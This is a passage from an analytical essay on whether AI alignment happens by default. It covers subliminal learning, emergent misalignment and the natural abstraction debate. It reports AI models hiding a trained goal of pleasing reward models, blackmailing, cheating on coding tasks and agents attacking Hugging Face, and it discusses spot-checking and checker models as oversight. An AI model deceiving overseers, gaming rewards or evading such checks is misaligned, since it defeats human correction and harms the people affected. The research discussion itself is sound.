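LessWrong readers raised two further problems with *It's Owl in the Numbers*. Zur and colleagues argued that entanglement is inevitable because a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has to fit into hidden states with only a few thousand numbers. But random directions in so many dimensions are almost at right angles. With 3,000 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity is only about 1 ÷ √3000, or 0.018, so crowding alone wouldn't produce much overlap. Another reader pointed to an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who shuffled the numbers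 among a teacher's replies. Each number stayed exactly as common, but much less of the preference passed to the student, so much of the signal must depend on which numbers appear together or in what order.

Later work by Schrodi and colleagues weakened the explanation further. Students still acquired the preference when they trained only on tokens that weren't entangled with it, according to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the few places in a list where teachers with different preferences would have predicted different next tokens.

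In their September 2026 replication, Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with lists of two-digit and one-digit numbers, expecting shorter numbers to carry less information. Instead, transmission became stronger as the numbers got shorter for every animal except pandas. A list of single digits can't contain "087", so the effect doesn't need a special three-digit token, although single digits might be entangled with animals too.

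Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured how well the overlap between output rows predicts the effect of prompting with a number. In Llama 3.1, the average correlation was 0.188 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Two small Qwen models that split numbers into digits showed no positive correlation once Velmurugan scored every digit in order. The models' weights stayed fixed, so these results limit what token overlap can explain about prompting but don't show what happens in training.

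### A preference as a direction in the network

Blank and colleagues looked inside the student instead. They described the teacher's preference as a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the hidden state *h*. They calculated one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

*v*_teacher = average of *h*(told to love cats) − *h*(neutral instruction)

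*v*_student = average of *h*(after training) − *h*(before training)

Both averages use the same set of number prompts. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, so the student had learned to behave as if someone were adding the teacher's vector.

Much of the effect depends on that direction. When the researchers removed *v*_teacher from the teacher's hidden states while it wrote its lists, students acquired almost none of the preference. Resetting the trained student along *v*_student removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The method also predicted cases where a preference would not transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs directly to a Qwen model had no effect on its stated favourite, and those preferences didn't transfer through number lists either.

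This account explains why Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning mostly fails when the teacher and student start from different base models. Two models may represent a love of cats with different directions, which then have different side effects on digits. In a test with Qwen and OLMo, adding a model's own vector made it better at predicting number lists from the same model, but adding OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

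The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts learners share, not where each network stores them, so the failure of transfer between models doesn't count against it. Successful transfer within a model is harder for the peripheral view to explain. A liking for cats changes which digits the network writes, and learning to write those digits also gives it the liking. Form and preference share a direction, and the alien-cognition view predicts that when they do, training on one will alter the other.

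### Effects that need a matching format

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular training shortcut. LoRA trains only a small correction to the model's weights, of the kind that repaired glitch tokens. The correction is made from two narrow tables, and their width is called the rank. In the models they tested, transmission was generally strongest at a middle rank and disappeared when training could adjust all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training.

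This limits the finding, but a risk remains because many commercial services use LoRA to let customers train models. Cloud and colleagues also got their most consistent results through a service run by OpenAI, which doesn't disclose the training method.

The student's preference also depended on the system message. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's usual message ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud") in every example. At rank 32, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same message, 19.9% when the message called it ChatGPT, and 12.9% when there was no message. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

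The effects of training on openly harmful material similarly depend on format. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. When they trained models on number lists instead, whether the models gave harmful answers depended on how similar the question's format was to that of the training data.

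In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. One of their datasets consists of unpopular tastes. Training on these can also cause emergent misalignment, even though a taste in music has little to do with morality. In the chat version, a user asks what kind of music the model likes, and it says it is fond of out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite music, and the function returns the same answer.

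Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The rate also fell when the researchers turned insecure code into requests for advice, so code isn't simply a weaker format than conversation.

Li and colleagues argue that the damage spreads to questions that the model already represented similarly to the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the farther a question's hidden state was from the average training example before training, the less "evil" the trained model's answer tended to be (an average rank correlation of −0.73). However, this distance reflects topic as well as format, and another language model scored the answers, with scores that agreed only moderately with people's.

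Li and colleagues found emergent misalignment to be more piecemeal than a common account suggests. On that account, training switches on a villainous character, which would fit the peripheral view well, since villains are a human idea. In an OLMo model, the directions associated with bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse.

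### Character on the markers between speakers

Chat formatting alone can transmit a preference. Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment with an empty system message, so that the training lists and test questions shared only the special tokens that mark who is speaking. Student models could still learn to prefer owls or wolves. Applying the trained correction only at those markers reproduced the effect, while applying it everywhere except the markers removed it. The effect also disappeared when the researchers left the markers out of both training and testing.

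An earlier experiment had found signs of a model's character at the same kind of position. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret aim so that other teams could practise finding it. The aim concerned reward models, networks that developers train to imitate human judgments and then use to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained Haiku on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the biases.

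The model learned to exploit the other five as well. It had evidently picked up a general aim to please reward models, and further training taught it to hide that aim.

Marks and colleagues then used a tool that breaks hidden states down into features, patterns that researchers interpret by looking at the texts that activate them most. In 100 ordinary conversations, they recorded which features were active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written any of its reply. Eighty-three features were active on more than 90% of the markers. Two of these, active on 96% and 91%, represented the invented biases.

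The marker may therefore be a place where the network combines what it has learned about the character it is about to play. Marks and colleagues say they formed this hypothesis only after noticing one of the features there. The feature's presence also doesn't show that the marker caused the model's behaviour, though Nief and colleagues' switching experiment gives causal evidence for a simpler preference.

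The speaker label made some difference to how often the model's text contained information about the biases. When the researchers let the model write the user's turns as well, it appeared in those turns in 1.2% of transcripts, compared with 0.2% for the assistant's turns. When the model wrote text with no chat format, from prompts that mentioned the assistant, the rate was 11.4%.

The documents described the biases in plain English, and the model learned from their content, so none of this shows that a surface pattern gave the model its aim. The markers show where a character learned in training can become active. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a public version of the model in December 2025 (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*), which lets other researchers test whether removing the features only at the markers changes its behavior.

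### When the scorer likes lists

Real reward models are said to give higher scores to long answers, bulleted lists and bold text. A chatbot trained on those scores will learn to write in that style. This is a more ordinary way for form to enter training than signals hidden in numbers.

Researchers can measure such a bias by comparing pairs of answers that differ in one respect, as *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) does. To test for a preference for lists, they would score the same advice once as a paragraph and once as bullets, then average the difference over many questions. Readers may prefer the bullets too, so a difference in scores isn't enough to show a bias. The study therefore looked for features that raise a reward model's scores but that people don't like, using Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments in place of people's. This method could miss the bias if the language model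 used as the judge had learned the same bias toward certain formatting.

Rewarding a model for using too many bullet points would change its values, and not only its style, if the model learned from the reward that its job was to please the scorer, even at the user's expense. Something close to this happened in the auditing experiment. Marks and colleagues showed their model a made-up news article claiming that reward models give higher scores to answers with blocks of computer code, then asked it an unrelated question about solar panels. The model put its answer in a code block that served no purpose. But it had already been trained to exploit such biases, so the example doesn't show that rewarding bullet points would give an ordinary chatbot the same aim.

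### Strange lessons, familiar traits

Defenders of the peripheral view can reply that all these findings are about how networks learn, whereas their view is about what a trained network understands. The student models acquired traits that anyone can recognize, such as a love of pandas or a favourite politician.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives this reply some support. Training a student on a teacher's number lists tended to raise its preference for things similar to the teacher's favourite, sometimes by more than its preference for the favourite itself. The groups of things that rose together recurred across five models, with median correlations of 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals. They also recurred when the teachers wrote code or chemical symbols instead of numbers. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often chose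 the wolverine, and that students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees. If a preference spreads to related concepts, and different models relate concepts in roughly the same way, then training on the numbers changes the student's preferences through a structure of concepts that isn't peculiar to one network.

Even some of the links between numbers and animals could come from human writing. One reader of *Was It Owl a Dream*, an informal study that cast doubt on entanglement, suggested that "087" is the number that looks most like "OWL". Another, commenting on *It's Owl in the Numbers*, connected owls with 121, the plate number of the snowy owl in an 1827 book of American birds. Both suggestions are guesses, and neither would explain why 23 is linked to cats.

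The reply works better for concepts than for values. People don't come to love pandas by copying out random numbers written by someone who loves them, so even if the student's trait is ordinary, the way it acquires that trait is unlike anything in human learning. The peripheral view's prediction was about how traits are acquired, because it required the network to have learned to keep form and values separate, which these networks had not done under some kinds of training.

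### Separating the pattern from its source

Most of these experiments don't separate the effect of a surface pattern from the effect of the model that produced it. A better test would train copies of one model on three sets of number lists, matched for length and layout. A teacher model that excuses fraud would write the first set, and a neutral teacher would write the second. A simple program would generate the third by following an arbitrary rule, such as writing mostly even numbers. Researchers would give every copy the same moral dilemmas, repeating each one to measure how much a copy's answers normally vary. They would run the test with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, under familiar and unfamiliar system messages, and on several unrelated base models.

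If only the fraud-excusing teacher's number lists changed the verdicts, and only with LoRA and a familiar system message, the lists would be a narrow hidden channel between copies of a model. That would be compatible with the peripheral view. If the change also appeared with full training and a new system message, the network would be mixing form and values in a way that could show up in ordinary use. The alien-cognition view would get its strongest support if the arbitrary rule itself shifted moral verdicts in the same direction in models that had nothing else in common.

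## What each view implies for alignment by default

Alignment by default requires more of a model than reading text correctly. The model also has to care about roughly what people care about, and go on doing so in situations that its developers never tested. The optimistic argument has four steps:

1. Training on human text gives a model human concepts, including moral ones.
2. Further training ties the model's motives to those concepts.
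3. The tie holds in new situations.
4. It still holds when a capable system searches hard for ways to reach a goal.

Input-level quirks bear on some of these steps much more than others.

### Wentworth's case for human concepts

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) sets out an early version of the argument. Wentworth wrote before today's chatbots existed, but he imagined a similar two-stage training process, in which a network first learns to predict its data and developers then train it on information about what people want.

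He starts with the example of a simulation of every molecule in a forest. It would contain all the information about the trees, but nothing in it would identify them as trees. Yet some networks trained only for prediction have a single neuron, or direction in their hidden states, that responds to trees.

Wentworth explains this with the natural abstraction hypothesis. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no practical difference to anything far away, because random disturbances in between wipe out their effects. Only a summary of the tree matters at a distance. A network or person that can't track every molecule therefore predicts better by using that summary.

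Wentworth thinks human values have such a summary, even though they are a jumble of drives that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. He argues that a tree is a biological jumble too, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

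### From concepts to motives

He was much less hopeful about the next step, because any data about what people want is only a proxy for their values. A model trained on people's ratings could learn to do what they value or to do whatever earns a high rating, and these differ when the raters make mistakes.

Wentworth hoped that the ratings would be good enough to steer the model towards the representation of values it already had, but too noisy for it to work out how the raters produced them. He warned that ratings might not be able to meet both conditions. The version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that learned to please reward models shows what could happen if they don't, although the researchers produced that result on purpose.

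Assuming the representation exists, he put the chance of success at 10–20%. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, and his overall figure was about 10%. He roughly halved that for the long run, because the aligned system would have to help align its successors, and nobody would be certain it was aligned. He thought deception was the most likely failure. It need not be deliberate, because developers who keep whichever systems seem to behave well will favour systems that are good at appearing to behave well.

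Wentworth therefore thought alignment by default was possible but unlikely, and most of his doubt concerned models' motives. Even proof that models have human concepts would have raised his estimate of its probability only to 10–20%.

### Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's best guess was that changing his mind about the natural abstraction hypothesis alone would turn his outlook into Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and that its thoughts aren't built from the concepts people use.

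If Yudkowsky is right about concepts, Wentworth argued, nobody could reliably translate human concepts into the AI's terms. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would protect whatever matched its own idea of "humans", and might replace us with something that took fewer resources to maintain. Instructions would fail for the same reason. Wentworth considered a 99% chance of doom reasonable in that case, but put the chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about this at only about 10–20%.

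Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was milder than his 2022 statement. He said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because it depends on effort, and an AI may have nothing like effort. He also considered human values heavily reflective.

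Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, thought a good predictor of people would still need a concept of the values they profess. People use those values to understand themselves, and their self-image affects what they do. This applies especially to language models, since they first learn to predict what people write.

The exchange limits how much the experiments on rebuilding words can settle, because those experiments used words like "France" and "median", which are more like "electron" than "cruelty".

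Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagreed less about an AI's motives than about its concepts. Yudkowsky suspected that their main disagreement was over whether current training methods can reliably make an AI pursue any chosen goal, even when it has the right concept. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect current methods to do this either, and that his hopes rested on other techniques.

### Characters learned from human writing

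A more recent account makes the step from concepts to motives look easier. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a network has to model people to predict what they write. Suppose a woman in a story asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the network needs some model of his loyalty and ambition. The first stage of training therefore teaches it to simulate many characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users mostly talk to.

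On this account, developers select a kind of character that human writing already describes, so they don't have to create values from nothing. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant, and the network shifts towards the sort of character who would respond that way.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the shift. Suppose the network starts at odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious. A well-meaning programmer slips a security hole into someone's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the odds are

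(99 × 0.01) to (1 × 0.5), or about 2 to 1

The probability of a malicious Assistant has risen from 1% to about 34%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it about equally often, and the probability would have stayed at about 1%. These numbers are invented, and training doesn't literally calculate them, but real models change in the same direction. Emergent misalignment fits this pattern and disappears when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code.

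In another experiment that Marks, Lindsey and Olah cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Similarly, work on hidden states has found that activating features that respond to sycophancy or secrecy in human characters also produces those traits in the Assistant.

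A character drawn from human writing can still have bad values. Marks, Lindsey and Olah gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Rogue AIs in human writing often have this goal, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's later training encouraged it.

Some findings fit the account less well. In subliminal learning, a reader could infer nothing about the writer's character from the lists of numbers. Li and colleagues also found unrelated directions for insecure code and bad medical advice, which is odd if both select the same villainous character.

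Marks, Lindsey and Olah leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The network might only simulate the character, much as an operating system runs a program. Or it might have aims of its own and play the Assistant to serve them. In that case, the Assistant's pleasantness would be weak evidence of what the whole system would do.

### Which steps the quirks affect

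| Step | If the quirks are peripheral | If the quirks run deep |
|---|---|---|
| Human concepts | Stands | Weakens, because the model's categories may depart from ours in unusual cases |
| Motives tied to concepts | Untouched | Still a separate question, but the motives may attach to a slightly different concept |
| New situations | Fails whenever the model misreads the situation | Weakens even when the model reads everything correctly |
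| Hard search | Could turn up options that the model misreads | Could turn up options that the model's concept wrongly approves |

On the peripheral view, a model with good values can still do harm by accident. For example, an assistant tidying a company's files might misread a folder name that contains a glitch token and delete records it meant to keep. Misreading can affect refusals too, since attackers have obtained unsafe answers by splitting requests into unusual tokens.

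Developers can guard against such errors without changing the model's values. They can make sure text is tokenized in the usual way, ask the model to restate an instruction before acting on it, or give the same text to a model with a different tokenizer.

These precautions wouldn't help if the quirks come from flaws in the model's concepts. A model whose concept of fraud depended on features that people consider irrelevant could read and restate a contract accurately and still approve the fraud in it. To find the flaw, developers would have to test the model on many unusual frauds without knowing in advance which kinds to try.

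The models' unsettled moral verdicts suggest something between the two. They weaken the third step mainly in close cases, where people are likely to disagree too.

### Understanding values without acting on them

A con artist can understand trust better than the victim does. Similarly, a language model might understand human values very well without those values guiding its behavior. The peripheral view would then be right, but alignment by default would still fail at the second step.

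Some failures of current models look more like this than like misreading. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) discusses the incidents that Yudkowsky and Soares present as signs of alien drives, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A better tokenizer wouldn't have prevented either. Blackmail also requires some grasp of what the victim fears, so it doesn't suggest the model lacked the relevant concepts.

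Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, call every behaviour on the list distinctly human. They add that such behaviour is rare in both chatbots and people, and that anyone willing to accept superintelligent humans should also accept AIs that are morally similar to humans.

They are right that the list is poor evidence of alien concepts. But human motives are less reassuring in a very powerful system than in an ordinary person. One reader replied that a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, probably because of selfish preferences.

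### Alien motives that are still safe

Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) that an AI could have alien motives and still behave safely. He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic and said he was speaking only for himself.

Carlsmith calls motives human-like if they are built from human concepts, whatever their content. By this definition, a machine that wanted only to make what we call paperclips would have human-like motives. He thinks it is plausible, but not certain, that current training produces alien motives.

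Whether alien motives would be disastrous depends on what people build the AI to do. Yudkowsky distinguishes a sovereign AI, which people would trust to shape the entire future without correction, from a corrigible one, which doesn't fully share human values but doesn't seize control. Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign AI would need almost perfect values. An AI that pursued a slightly wrong goal as hard as possible could create a world without anything people care about.

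But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely. These AIs mainly have to refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or taking power, and he thinks this leaves more room for error.

He illustrates this with two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that agreed with honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some other cases. Suppose the first AI is safe because it won't lie to gain power. The second will be just as safe if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it meets. Similarly, two friends may disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be honest and still trust each other in practice.

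Adversarial images suggest that an image classifier's concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours, but the classifier may still label new photographs of cats reliably. Carlsmith argues that alien motives in an AI imply strange behaviour on some inputs, and that it takes a further argument to show that the behaviour will be catastrophic on the inputs that matter.

He also distinguishes wanting power from trying to take it. An AI with a strange long-term goal may have some reason to seek power, but other motives can outweigh it. The AI may be satisfied with what it can achieve legitimately, averse to the actions that taking power would require, or worried about what would happen if it failed. Developers can also limit its opportunities to take power.

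### Where Carlsmith's argument is vulnerable

Carlsmith discusses two ways such restraints might fail. First, an AI pursuing a difficult goal could find a harmful plan that its rules don't cover. An AI that refuses to lie, for instance, may look for a way to take control without saying anything false. Second, the rules could have the wrong weight. If they are too weak, the goal overrides them, and if they are too strong, the AI may become so obsessed with avoiding the slightest risk of a lie that it is of little use. Both problems would arise even if the AI's concepts were completely human.

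A commenter on the essay doubted that training would make the rules part of what the AI wants. The commenter argued that because developers reward AIs mostly for results, the AI's planning would aim at results, and the rules would restrict that planning from outside. A sufficiently intelligent planner would then find ways around the rules.

Carlsmith agrees that goals and rules are in tension. He also accepts that alien concepts make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives. He concludes only that alien motives don't make disaster certain.

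If he is right, whether an AI is safe depends on which cases it gets wrong as well as on how deep the quirks run. The moral verdicts that changed with layout were mostly on close cases, and lying to an overseer or resisting shutdown is rarely a close case. But the studies didn't test models on acts like these, so nobody yet knows whether models would still refuse to do them if the layout changed.

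### Whether good behaviour counts as evidence

Some researchers have become much more optimistic because current models usually behave well. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, describes them as "really nice and somewhat naive" and argues that getting AIs to intend what people want is basically happening already. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The Transformer article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Both men changed their minds before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

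Carlsmith thinks pessimists often use such evidence selectively. They treat a strange failure as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that it is easy. By the rules of probability, if seeing a failure should make someone more pessimistic, not seeing one should make them less so.

For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. They expect an alarming failure within a year with a probability of 90% if it is hard and 60% if it is easy. After a failure, the probability that alignment is hard should become

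(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

After a year without one, it should become

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 20%

In this case, the year without a failure would be stronger evidence than the failure. With other numbers, the failure would be stronger evidence. Carlsmith says only that both outcomes should count as evidence.

Pessimists have several answers. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay said that Yudkowsky and Soares were already pessimistic before the failures appeared, and that the failures hadn't made them much more so. The commenter added that, on their theory, good behaviour is weak evidence, because an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well while it couldn't escape control. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers train chatbots to seem friendly, so a friendly answer reveals little about what produced it.

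Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would make any kindness suspicious. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. But the comparison assumes part of what is in dispute. We trust the coworker partly because we know what people are like, and Krueger used the bar exam example to argue that we can't rely on that knowledge when we judge an AI.

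They also note that millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that never appeared in training. This is evidence, but it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of conversations. If a model behaves well in all of them for the same reason, a million conversations may provide little more evidence than a thousand varied ones.

The pessimists' most important answer, which Carlsmith attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares, is that today's AIs may only occasionally face situations radically unlike their training, while a superintelligent AI would face them constantly because its intelligence would give it so many new options. Carlsmith considers this plausible but not inevitable. Developers might increase an AI's abilities only while it has no chance to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level. They might also keep checking and correcting a random sample of its real work,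 so the AI couldn't tell which tasks were being checked.

### When a search finds the errors

Yudkowsky and Soares also see the strange behaviour of current models on adversarial inputs as a guide to how a smarter AI would act. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody has given a reason to expect future AIs to work in environments that select their inputs adversarially. But an AI that searches through many plans may select some adversarial inputs itself.

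Suppose an AI checks whether each possible plan is acceptable, and for one plan in 1,000 it judges a bad plan to be good. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one among *n* plans is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Plans considered | Chance of at least one bad plan judged good |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The AI won't necessarily choose the bad plan. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans for making money, and about 500 pass its check. If it picks one of those at random, it has only about a 0.2% chance of picking a misjudged plan. The chance is the same if it picks the most profitable plan, as long as misjudged plans are no more profitable than the others.

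The danger arises when the misjudged plans also score highest on whatever the AI is trying to maximize. A fraud that passes the check may well earn more than any honest plan. If it always does, the AI will choose a fraud whenever one passes, and the chance of a bad choice rises from 0.2% to 63%.

The same thing can happen if the AI searches for the plan it rates as most moral, because the plans with the highest ratings tend to be ones it has overrated. Carlsmith therefore prefers to use moral concepts as filters, which can be less exact. Recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph takes a less exact concept than creating the most catlike image possible. Similarly, an honest person rules out dishonest acts and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest act. But the frauds in the example got through a filter of this kind, and Carlsmith concedes in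 a footnote that small errors matter when a rule has to constrain the pursuit of another goal.

Independence is a strong assumption, because many plans are variations on one idea, and an AI that misjudges one will probably misjudge the rest. If the 1,000 plans formed ten groups of 100, and the AI always judged every plan in a group the same way, the chance of at least one error would fall to about 1%, but any error would give the AI 100 bad plans to choose from.

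A second model could check the plans. If it also made one error in 1,000, independently of the first, both would approve the same bad plan once in a million. Across 1,000 plans, the chance of this happening would be about 0.1%.

Whether the errors are independent depends partly on which view of the quirks is right. Misreadings caused by tokens vary with the tokenizer, so a checker with a different tokenizer should catch most of them. They may also be rare, because models usually write in normal tokens and would seldom see unusual token splits when reviewing their own plans. Errors caused by alien concepts could be harder to catch. Adversarial images made for one network often fool others, and if models' moral concepts share similar faults, the checker would approve many of the same bad plans.
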